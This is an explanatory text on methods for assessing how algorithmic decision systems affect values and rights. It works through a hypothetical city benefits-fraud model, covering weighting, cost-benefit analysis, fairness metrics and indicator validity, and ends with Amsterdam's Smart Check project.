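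The written answers give little reason to trust the ratings. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain its ratings for both rights and equality. It described the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is entitled to a higher benefit, yet it rated the economic impact as little to none. It also earned a safeguard point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other, which is hard to reconcile with the four risk points. At Level I, the department didn't need an expert review, but it planned random spot checks by staff.

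Mantelero criticises the Canadian method for combining several rights in one variable. A department that expects serious harm to equality and none to privacy has to give one rating for both. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risks it can give a department that never investigated a harm fewer points than one that investigated and found it. Written explanations could help, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer.

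The score determines only how much scrutiny a system gets, not whether its benefits justify its harms. A rough total may be good enough for that, particularly if the government added a rule that any "very high" rating puts a system at Level III or above. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board's team bases each question's points on its significance relative to the others, and calls the tool a work in progress. The points therefore reflect a judgement about which concerns matter most, though a department filling in the form may not notice it.

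### Multi-criteria analysis

Multi-criteria analysis makes this judgement explicit. Assessors score each option on each value, multiply every score by a weight, and add up the results. The weights sum to 1. For three values, the formula is:

Total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3)

Suppose that the city compares its model with manual checks of 2,000 applications chosen at random. To avoid the 1,940 delays calculated earlier, it plans to pay first in most cases, and expects to delay only 400 correct payments where a document is missing. It scores both options from 0 to 10:

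- **Correct spending:** One point stands for 100,000 euros saved, so the model scores 9. Random checks would find only about 90,000 euros of errors. The city guesses that they would also make applicants more careful and prevent another 310,000 euros of errors, for a score of 4.
- **Prompt payment:** An option scores 10 if no correct payment is late and loses a point for every 200 that are. The model scores 3 and random checks score 8.
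- **Equal treatment:** There is no obvious unit, so a panel has to judge. It gives the model 4, because the model would probably flag a larger share of group A's applications. Random checks get 8. They select both groups at the same rate, but group A would still face more demands for repayment.

| | Correct spending | Prompt payment | Equal treatment | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.35, 0.35 |
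|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.15 |
| Random manual checks | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

With the first set of weights, the model's total is 9 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8, and the model wins. With the second set it loses, although the scores are the same. If prompt payment and equal treatment have equal weights, the model wins whenever correct spending has more than about 47% of the total weight.

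The first set of weights also shows how a total can hide a serious effect. If the model's score for equal treatment fell from 4 to 0, its total would be 6.0, still above 5.6, so even the worst possible result for equal treatment would not change the decision. A city that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum score for equal treatment and discard any option below it before adding up the scores.

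The scores are as open to doubt as the weights. Without the guess that applicants would be more careful, random checks would score 0.9 for correct spending, and their totals would be 3.74 and 5.87. Random checks would still rank first with the second set of weights, so that result doesn't depend on the guess.

Adding a better option may do more good than arguing about weights. One such option is the milder alternative from the necessity test, which is to pay on time and check the flagged applications afterwards. If it recovered 720,000 euros, the 80% assumed in that test, it would score 7.2 for correct spending and 10 for prompt payment. Even if equal treatment stayed at 4, its totals under the two sets of weights would be 7.12 and 7.06, higher than both other options under either set. However, none of the three scores includes the effect on families who would have to pay back 1,500 euros.

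### Where the weights come from

Few people can say offhand whether prompt payment deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.35. In pairwise comparison, people judge two values at a time. The best-known version is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People rate each pair on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (an extreme difference).

Suppose city officials judge correct spending to be three times as important as either prompt payment or equal treatment. The ratio is 3 to 1 to 1, which gives weights of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, the first set in the table.

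With more values, the answers are rarely so consistent. An official might call correct spending three times as important as prompt payment, and prompt payment twice as important as privacy. Correct spending should then be six times as important as privacy, but the official may say four. Saaty's method calculates weights that fit the answers as well as possible and measures how inconsistent the answers are, so the official can reconsider them if the inconsistency is large.

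The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of values, and the telemedicine company's 14 core values would need 91. The best-worst method reduces this to 25, because people choose the most and least important values and compare the others only with those two. Ziegfeld and colleagues mention this method but object that many such approaches give little insight into people's reasons. In their workshop on the lung-disease app, participants placed cards along an arrow, leaving larger gaps for larger differences in importance, and explained their choices aloud.

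"Three times as important" is hard to interpret unless people know what range each scale covers. A difference of only ten late payments should hardly affect the choice between two options, even if most of the city's residents agree that prompt payment matters enormously. It is better to ask people how much they care about the difference between the worst and best scores on each scale. Specialists call this swing weighting.

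The city can also convert its weights into a euro value for each late payment avoided. With the first set, 100,000 euros adds 0.6 to the total and 200 fewer late payments add 0.2, so avoiding one late payment is worth about 167 euros. With the second set, it is worth about 583 euros. A councillor may well find it easier to judge whether 167 euros is too little than whether a weight of 0.2 is too low.

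Different groups will give different weights, and averaging them can conceal the disagreement. If the finance department chose 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the model would score 7.9 and random checks 4.8. If a panel of applicants chose 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, random checks would score 7.2 and the model 4.6. Averaging the two sets of weights gives the model 6.25 and random checks 6.0, which makes the choice look close although neither group thinks it is.

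*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) sets out a method for scoring countries' AI laws, and some of its rules would suit the city too. Evaluators who want their own weights must declare and justify them before scoring anything, which makes it harder to choose weights that produce the desired winner. They should test other assumptions when totals are close. If they can't score an entire category, they give no overall score. Under that rule, a city with no evidence on equal treatment would have to say so rather than enter a 4.

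### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common unit. Analysts estimate what each effect is worth, add up the benefits and subtract the costs. Governments often do this for new rules. For example, the ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, drafted an impact assessment of its guidance on automated decisions. The draft has a chapter on costs and benefits, and an appendix on what it costs organisations to become familiar with the guidance.

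The city's model would save 900,000 euros and cause 4,200 weeks of waiting. Leaving aside staff costs, it passes the test if a week of waiting costs applicants less than about 214 euros on average. This figure is useful because the city can investigate whether late fees, interest on loans and missed meals come anywhere near it.

Whether the 900,000 euros is a benefit depends on whose gains and losses count. If the errors are overpayments, stopping them leaves more money with taxpayers and less with applicants. Economists usually call this a transfer and count it as neither a gain nor a loss to society. The city's accountants would count a saving of 900,000 euros, while an economist might count mainly the 4,200 weeks of waiting and the cost of staff time. The economist's count also seems incomplete, since many people think it matters that public money goes to those entitled to it.

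Analysts often price effects that nobody buys or sells by estimating people's willingness to pay. They either ask people or observe what they spend to avoid similar harms. The estimates depend on both how strongly people feel and how much they can afford. An applicant with savings might pay 100 euros to avoid a three-week delay, while one with 30 euros left might offer 10, although the delay would hurt her far more. When analysts add up these amounts in the usual way, the poorer applicant's interest counts for a tenth of the richer one's. Children count for little because they have no money of their own, and people who don't know that a model is assessing them won't offer anything to stop it.

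Analysts can correct for differences in income. The *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, has used a weight equal to the typical income divided by the person's income, with the result raised to the power of 1.3. For someone on a quarter of the typical income, the weight is about 6, so the 10 euros would count as about 61. The correction reduces the bias, but the choice of exponent is another judgement about values. With an exponent of 1, the 10 euros would count as 40.

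### Wellbeing-adjusted life years

Another approach is to measure how satisfied people are with their lives. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A one-point fall counts the same whether the person is rich or poor.

Suppose each late payment lowers one adult's life satisfaction by a full point for three weeks. The loss is 3/52 of a WELLBY per payment, or about 81 WELLBYs for all 1,400. In 2021 the UK Treasury recommended a value of £13,000 per WELLBY, in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At roughly 15,000 euros per WELLBY, the delays would cost about 1.2 million euros, more than the model saves. If satisfaction fell by only half a point, they would cost about 600,000 euros, less than the model saves. The break-even drop is about three quarters of a point, and few cities would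 have data precise enough to tell whether the actual drop was larger or smaller.

A life-satisfaction score, like a survey of moods, misses losses that people don't feel. Someone who has been poor for years may give a fairly high score because he expects little. Adding the scores also treats 20 people losing a tenth of a point each the same as one person losing two points, even if that person is in despair.

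Havrda and Rakova use life satisfaction more cautiously in their wellbeing assessment, as one of several measures on a dashboard. They also note that assessments of public policy usually show how costs and benefits fall on different groups. For the city, this would mean reporting the delays in groups A and B separately, whatever the total.

### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers think that better data would not solve the problem. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A common test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the council cannot say whether the model or random checks would be better. If the two were equal, an extra 1,000 euros in savings from the model should make it the better option. If the council is still undecided, the two can't have been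 equal.

Raz also thought that some goods depend on people refusing to put a price on them. Someone who would consider selling a friendship, even at a very high price, doesn't understand what it is to have a friend. Equal treatment may be similar. An official who asked how many euros would justify treating group A worse might seem to misunderstand the right to equality.

Ruth Chang argues that things can be compared even without a common unit. Creativity has no unit, yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that improving the painter in small steps, until he is as creative as Michelangelo, should not suddenly make him impossible to compare with Mozart. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on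 a par". On this view, the council can compare the model to random checks and still find that neither is better. It may then reasonably commit to one, but a calculation that puts one ahead by 0.25 points would be misleading.

Defenders of a common measure reply that every decision implies a trade-off. A city that adopts the model accepts 1,400 late payments for 900,000 euros, so it acts as if avoiding a late payment were worth no more than about 643 euros, whether or not it states that figure. Leaving the figure unstated may also waste money. If the benefits office rejects a measure that would prevent late payments for 200 euros each, while the housing office spends 600 euros to prevent each similar delay, the city could prevent more delays with the same budget by moving money from the housing office to the benefits office.

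This is a good argument for checking whether decisions are consistent, but it doesn't prove that there is one correct price. The city's choice shows only an upper limit for this case, and the council might never have thought of the delays in euros. It may also have good reasons to spend more on some delays than on others, such as when a family is about to lose its home. But the city can't reasonably refuse to compare and then proceed as if it had given nothing up.

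### Keeping the results separate

Rights-based methods often don't combine their ratings into a total score. According to Rijo, the European Commission's research-ethics note rules out averaging its ratings across rights. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) calculates a separate numerical score for each ethical principle, as a percentage of the maximum for that principle. A system might score 80% on one principle and 10% on another.

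There are still good reasons to combine the results. A total lets a government sort many systems quickly, and people can criticise published weights in a way they can't criticise a manager's overall impression. Someone who reads 17 separate ratings will probably still form an overall judgement, and may give too much weight to the first one.

But the people who gain are often not the people who lose. Faster payments to group B do not help an applicant in group A who waits longer because of a biased model. She could also bring a discrimination claim, and the city could not defend itself by showing that it had protected everyone's privacy. Averaging also makes a system look safer when the list includes rights that the system hardly affects. Suppose assessors rate 17 rights from 1 to 4, and one right scores 4 while the others score 1. The average is about 1.2, but it would have been about 1.4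 if they had left out ten of the rights that scored 1.

For these reasons, a total score seems acceptable for deciding which systems to examine first, but not for approving a system that may seriously harm one group.

A decision-maker with separate results can let the worst rating determine what happens next, much as the most cautious advice prevailed in the workshop on the lung-disease app. The rule that any very severe impact needs a safeguard works this way. It protects each right, but a single mistaken rating can change the outcome. If each of 17 ratings had an independent 5% chance of being mistakenly high, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 58%. Someone should therefore check the worst rating before acting on it. The rule also treats a system with one high rating the same as a system with ten.

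The city could then set the options side by side, using levels for rights and euros for money:

| | Model, check before payment | Model, check after payment | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on social security | Medium | Low | Low |
| Impact on non-discrimination | High | Medium | Low |
| Impact on data protection | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Estimated savings | 900,000 euros | 720,000 euros | 400,000 euros |

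Checking after payment is at least as good for every right as checking before payment, and better for two of them, but it costs the city 180,000 euros. If the council accepts that cost, it still has to compare this option with random checks, which are better for non-discrimination and data protection but save 320,000 euros a year less. It then has to decide whether that difference justifies running every applicant's data through a model and checking group A more often. The proportionality test can help structure that decision. Since most of the savings from random checks are a guess, the council might first try them for a few months.

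## Choosing indicators for values

The city could count euros and late payments, but it had to estimate a score for equal treatment because nobody can observe equal treatment directly. Dignity and autonomy can't be observed directly either, so an assessor can only observe things that seem related to them, such as complaints, waiting times or survey answers. A measurable quantity used to represent a value is called an indicator.

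*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its account of this problem from the social sciences, where researchers have long studied things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social status. These are called constructs. To measure a construct, researchers decide what it means, choose quantities they can observe, and assume some relation between the two. For instance, someone who measures social status by income assumes that status rises with income, and will underrate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

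Even income can be hard to measure. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period that started when the person applied. If one monthly wage of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and the next on 29 April, the system could count both as a single month's income and cut the benefit. The payment records were correct, but the total overstated the claimant's monthly income.

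### What makes an indicator valid

An indicator should be reliable, meaning it gives similar results as long as the thing it measures stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher. A statistical model that calculated teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. The developers of Universal Credit might have found its problem with a similar check, by moving the start of the month and seeing whether a claimant's calculated income changed.

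An indicator should also be valid, meaning it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. If the city uses complaints per 1,000 checks as an indicator of respectful treatment, one aspect of dignity, the complaint rate should reflect how respectfully people are treated.

| Kind of validity | What to ask | Complaints as an indicator of respect |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since people probably complain more when staff are rude |
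| Content | Does the indicator cover everything that matters about the value, and nothing else? | No, because some people feel humiliated and stay silent |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same value? | The city could compare it with interviews about how staff treated people |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something different by mistake? | It may partly measure how well people write official letters |
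| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | Offices with few complaints should have fewer applicants who give up |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the value? | Complaints should fall if caseworkers phone applicants before they withhold a payment |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A manager might hide the complaints form |

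Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so an indicator that fails one test can still be useful. The city could keep counting complaints as long as it didn't take a low number as proof of respect.

Content validity is especially difficult for values because people disagree about what a value includes. Jacobs and Wallach think assessors should at least state which meaning they have chosen. Assessors then have to find the right components and combine them correctly. The choice of indicator also depends on the field, so one that works for a school may mislead a bank. Jenkins and colleagues point out that tailoring a service to each customer, which may be welcome elsewhere, can lead to price discrimination in finance.

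A plausible indicator can do serious harm. Some US healthcare providers used models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The models predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients who cost the most need the most care. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in health, which is a failure of predictive validity. More accurate cost forecasts would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong indicator of need.

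Comparing two indicators helps only if at least one is sound. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would count false arrests as reoffending and miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

There is little direct evidence that indicators for AI track the harms people suffer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its data, to a harm users experienced.

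### From a core value to a threshold

In value-based engineering, a team first settles the core values and their qualities, then writes requirements for each quality and sets a minimum threshold for each requirement. The team numbers the entries so that an auditor can trace a requirement back to the value behind it.

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* treats informed consent as a value quality in its telemedicine case. The company would have to describe its use of data in a way patients understand, obtain their consent without pressure, make it easy to refuse, and prevent them from agreeing to something they don't understand. Without thresholds for these requirements, a company could satisfy their wording with little effort. Spiekermann and Winkler mention firms that rely on long legal texts or cover half the screen with a consent form until the user agrees.

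For the city, one chain might look like this:

| Step | The city's entry | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Financial security | |
| Value quality | Payment on time | Whether the benefit is enough to live on |
| Requirement | Caseworkers check flagged applications quickly | Delays with other causes, such as a letter sent to an old address |
| Minimum threshold | The city pays 95% of correct flagged applications within ten days | How long the other 5% wait, and who they are |

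Each step makes the value easier to test but also narrower. If 1,400 correct applications are flagged in a year, a 95% threshold still allows 70 late payments. If these went mostly to people with complicated lives, such as a woman who left her documents behind when she fled a violent partner, the city could meet its threshold while failing the applicants who most need the money. A councillor who saw only "95%, achieved" could not tell which applicants had been paid late.

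Setting the threshold is also a value judgement. Only 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers concerned discussed where to set the limit. Spiekermann and Winkler want organisations to agree on minimum standards with stakeholders, because a company that sets its own may choose whatever is easiest to meet. A ten-day wait that the city's finance department considers short might be too long for an applicant who has no food.

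### Equal treatment in the benefits example

Suppose that 30% of the city's model's flags are correct in each group, and that it finds half of each group's errors. If errors occur in 4% of group A's applications and 2% of group B's, there will be a large difference in delays between the groups, even though most people would probably say the model treats them equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
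| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Applications with an error | 800 | 400 |
| Errors found | 400 | 200 |
| All flags (errors found ÷ 0.3) | 1,333 | 667 |
| Correct applications flagged | 933 | 467 |
| All correct applications | 19,200 | 19,600 |
| Share of correct applications flagged | 4.9% | 2.4% |

An applicant in group A who has made no mistake is thus twice as likely to wait three weeks as one in group B. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gives a formula that explains why:

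FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

| Term | Meaning in the city | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of applications that contain an error | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| PPV (positive predictive value) | Share of flags that are right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FNR (false negative rate) | Share of errors that the model misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FPR (false positive rate) | Share of correct applications that the model flags | 0.049 | 0.024 |

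The formula follows from counting. In a group with N applications, pN contain an error, and the model finds pN × (1 − FNR) of these. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, in this case 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the number of correct applications, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out. For the two groups:

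- Group A: 0.04/0.96 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0486
- Group B: 0.02/0.98 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0238

Only the first factor differs between the groups, so the difference in error rates explains the whole gap. As long as those rates differ, no model can equalise all three measures unless it never flags a correct application or finds no errors.

A different model could equalise the delays but would make one of the other measures unequal. The three models below each flag 2,000 applications, find 600 errors and delay 1,400 correct payments. They differ only in how they divide these results between the two groups.

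| Group A / group B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 30% / 30% | 37% / 22% | 30% / 30% |
| Errors found | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 37% / 76% |
| Correct applications flagged | 4.9% / 2.4% | 3.6% / 3.6% | 3.6% / 3.6% |

Choosing between the models means choosing between values. Under model 1, a flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but honest applicants in A are more likely to be delayed. Model 2 gives honest applicants in both groups the same risk of delay, but flags people in B on weaker evidence. Model 3 also equalises that risk, but an applicant in B who makes a mistake is twice as likely to be caught as one in A. Mathematics can show that the city has to give something up, but not which of these inequalities is the least unfair.

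People can easily mistake the choice of an indicator for a technical question, as happened in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, as measured by arrests, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, and that debating in mathematical terms excludes the people with most at stake.

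*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a measure based on how the decision affects people. If a wrong result puts someone in jail, equal false positive rates matter most. If it only leads to a second look, it may matter more that the test misses the same share of cases in each group. By this reasoning, the city should compare how often each group is wrongly flagged if it checks applications before payment. If it pays first and checks afterwards, a wrong flag does an applicant little harm, and missed errors that later turn into debts may matter more.

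Equal error rates aren't always an improvement. In an example from the same paper, a common cut-off gives false positive rates of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises its rate to 26.9%, almost equal to the first group's. The model then misses fewer cases in the second group, but the first group is no better off. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Yurrita and colleagues note that a system with equal error rates may still be unfair if the rates are too high.

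The way the city presents a result can also decide whether the model passes a test. Rismani and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. The city pays 95.1% of A's correct applications on time and 97.6% of B's. A's rate is 97% of B's, so the model passes. If the city instead compares the share of payments delayed, B's rate is 49% of A's, and the model fails the same test on the same data.

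The error rates of 4% and 2% need checking too, because the city knows only about errors that somebody has found. If caseworkers used to examine group A's applications more closely, the records may exaggerate the difference between the groups. None of the three measures addresses why group A makes more errors. If the application form is in a language that many people in A read poorly, translating it would do more for equal treatment than any adjustment to the model.

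### Whether assessments favour what they can count

Some values have many more indicators than others. Of the 791 measures in the collection, 367 concern fairness, 167 transparency, 112 privacy and 84 trust. Seven other principles, including dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy, have only 79 combined.

Parts of privacy are easy to express in numbers. The k-value, for example, is the size of the smallest group of people whose records look alike. If it is ten, someone who sees the data can't narrow a record down to fewer than ten people. Spiekermann and Winkler list safety, security and privacy as values with established methods of risk assessment, but they consider many threats to social values harder to quantify.

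Dignity has no such unit, and one of the few measures for it is a questionnaire on whether a system makes people feel less than fully human. Solidarity is probably even harder to measure. The city could ask residents whether they are willing to support people in need, but their answers might change for many reasons unrelated to the model.

Assessors may neglect dignity because they can't count it. Yurrita and colleagues observe that audits of AI focus on bias and underrepresent values that are hard to quantify. The collection fits this explanation, but it covers research papers up to 2023, not completed impact assessments.

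Dignity and solidarity may have few indicators partly because few people were interested in them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, found transparency in 73, dignity in 13 and solidarity in only 6. Low interest can't be the whole explanation, because responsibility and the avoidance of harm appear in more than half of the guidelines and are still among the seven principles with few indicators. Trust appears in fewer guidelines than freedom and autonomy, but has more indicators than all seven together. Trust is no easier to observe than dignity, so researchers could probably develop more indicators for dignity if they wanted to.

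Organisations also leave out things that are easy to count. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new general-purpose models, and 248 later sources. Developers reported little on social impact and were reporting on environmental impact less often, although a company can measure its electricity use. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or comply with a rule. Ignorance may be another cause, since FRA (2025) found little awareness of the different rights that high-risk AI can affect.

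On this evidence, ease of counting probably influences which indicators exist, but commercial incentives and habit seem to influence what organisations report at least as much. The clearest risk is that a number measuring one part of a value can be taken as a measure of the whole. Yurrita and colleagues list seven signs that a system respects privacy. Five are documents, such as a statement of how long the organisation keeps the data, two are practices, and none is a number. A city that reported only a k-value would show that outsiders can't easily identify applicants, but not whether the applicants had any choice about handing over their data.

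### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can lose its validity once people's jobs or budgets depend on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Some US school districts used scores like Tim Clifford's to allocate resources and decide which teachers to keep. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test. Test results may once have been a fair sign of good teaching, but they became less reliable when teachers had a reason to raise them by other means.

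Suppose the city tells its benefits office to raise the share of correct flags from 30% to 35%. Caseworkers could do this by recording trivial mistakes, such as a missing postcode, as errors. If they did so for 100 of the 1,400 correct applications, 700 of the 2,000 flags, or 35%, would count as right, but no applicant would be paid sooner. If the software firm then retrained the model on these records, it would learn to flag missing postcodes.

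A second indicator can reveal this. The errors found would still be worth 900,000 euros in total, so the average would fall from 1,500 euros to about 1,286. An outsider could also recheck a random sample of flags.

The ten-day threshold has a similar weakness. Once an application has waited 11 days, it has missed the target, so a caseworker under pressure has more reason to deal with one that has waited nine. The city would need to monitor the longest waits as well as the 95% figure. Havrda and Rakova also warn that metrics encourage people to game them.

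### What surveys and interviews add

Spiekermann and Winkler point out that one user may appreciate the privacy a product offers while another doesn't notice it, so they recommend collecting people's stories and experiences to judge whether a design has succeeded. They also propose rating an organisation's "ethical maturity" by how many core values its design addresses. That rating would measure effort, which is useful to know, but a careful team can still build a system that humiliates people.

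Surveys can show how common an experience is. Havrda and Rakova suggest asking whether people feel safe around a driverless car, which accident figures alone would not reveal. About 17% of the measures Rismani and colleagues collected rely on people's perceptions. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which harms these measures indicate, but thought ignoring them could mean missing some harms. Perception-based measures, like life-satisfaction scores, also miss what people don't notice, such as the more frequent delays in group A, so the city needs the delay figures as well.

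A low response rate can make a survey almost useless. Suppose the city wrote to all 1,400 people whose correct payments were late, and 280 replied, 196 of them satisfied. The city could report 70% satisfaction, but the true share among all 1,400 could be anywhere from 14% to 94%, because nobody would know what the other 1,120 thought.

The city might also have a language model rate its letters for respectful tone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges. The city would have to check whether the same letter gets a similar rating twice, and whether the ratings match those given by applicants who have received such letters.

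Interviews are slower and cover fewer people, but they can change how a number should be interpreted. If complaints halved in the model's first year, the benefits office might conclude that applicants feel better treated. But if interviewers learned that many applicants believe a complaint will get their next application flagged, the drop would be a sign of fear.

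## Predicting effects before a system is in use

The city can count late payments and complaints only once its model is running, so until then every entry in its assessment is a forecast. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its effects at that stage to say what they should change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

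Collingridge's dilemma applies slightly differently to AI, because software is easy to change but the organisation around it is harder. The city's supplier could, within minutes, raise the score at which the model flags an application. But after five years, the city may have cut the jobs of the caseworkers who knew how to spot errors, and the council may have come to rely on the 900,000 euros in every budget.

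### Why forecasts go wrong

A common mistake is to test a model on cases unlike those it will handle in practice. Suppose the city's supplier tests the model on 1,000 applications from past investigations, half of which contain an error. The model finds half of the errors and wrongly flags 3.6% of the correct applications, just as it later does in the city. In the test, it makes 250 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, so 93% of its flags are right. In the city, where only 3% of applications contain an error, the same rates produce 600 correct flags and 1,400 wrong ones, so only 30% are right. Even if the supplier reported the 93% honestly, the city would expect far fewer late payments than it gets.

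People also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Caseworkers may read an application less carefully if the model has not flagged it. If they used to notice 100 errors a year in such applications and now miss them, the city loses 150,000 euros, a sixth of the expected gain. Some applicants may also put off reporting a move if they hear that a change of address leads to a check.

Other effects take years to build up. The model misses 600 errors a year, and unless someone finds them later, the city's records will show those applications as correct. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, it will learn to treat similar applications as safe and may miss more errors. A three-month test would not detect this effect because it would end before the first retraining.

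Without a baseline, a system's effect can be hard to judge even after launch. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI maths website that a school district in Arizona introduced for 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week did better in the year-end test than similar pupils who used the site less. But they may have been more motivated, and might have outscored the others even without the site.

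### Values that change with the technology

Assessors can predict a system's effects correctly and still judge them by values that people no longer hold a decade later. In *Design for value change* (2021), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes several ways values can change. A new value may emerge, as sustainability did in the late twentieth century. People may also come to rank a familiar value higher, understand it differently, or expect designs to meet new requirements because of it. For example, a city's residents might always have cared about privacy, but at first meant only that outsiders should not see their files. Later they might also object to the city drawing conclusions from those files.

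Sometimes a technology itself changes people's values. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped change what many people thought about sex outside marriage. Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink call this "techno-moral change", and in 2009 they explored it through the case of a pill against obesity. If such a pill became common, people might start to blame those who refused to take it.

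This makes later approval hard to interpret. If few residents object to the benefits model after ten years, they may have learned that it does little harm, or they may have stopped expecting the city to trust them. The city could get some idea of which explanation is right by asking people who recently moved from a place without such checks.

Van de Poel advises designing for change, so that people can alter a system, use it differently, or keep it because it remains acceptable under different values. Paying first and checking afterwards partly achieves the last of these. It would still suit a council that later cared more about poor families' security, but a model built around holding back payments would not.

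### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department took many of these problems seriously when it developed Smart Check, a model much like the invented city's. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

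Amsterdam's caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

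The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and took an unusual number of precautions:

- **Design:** It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual factors. The model used 15 of these, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background.
- **Assessment:** It carried out a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in a Dutch government register.
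- **Human control:** One employee would check whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff received training and instructions on not relying too heavily on the model.
- **Advice:** The city consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved.

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, and later met with it twice more. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable, and the city acted on some of it by using fewer factors and dropping age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only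 around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

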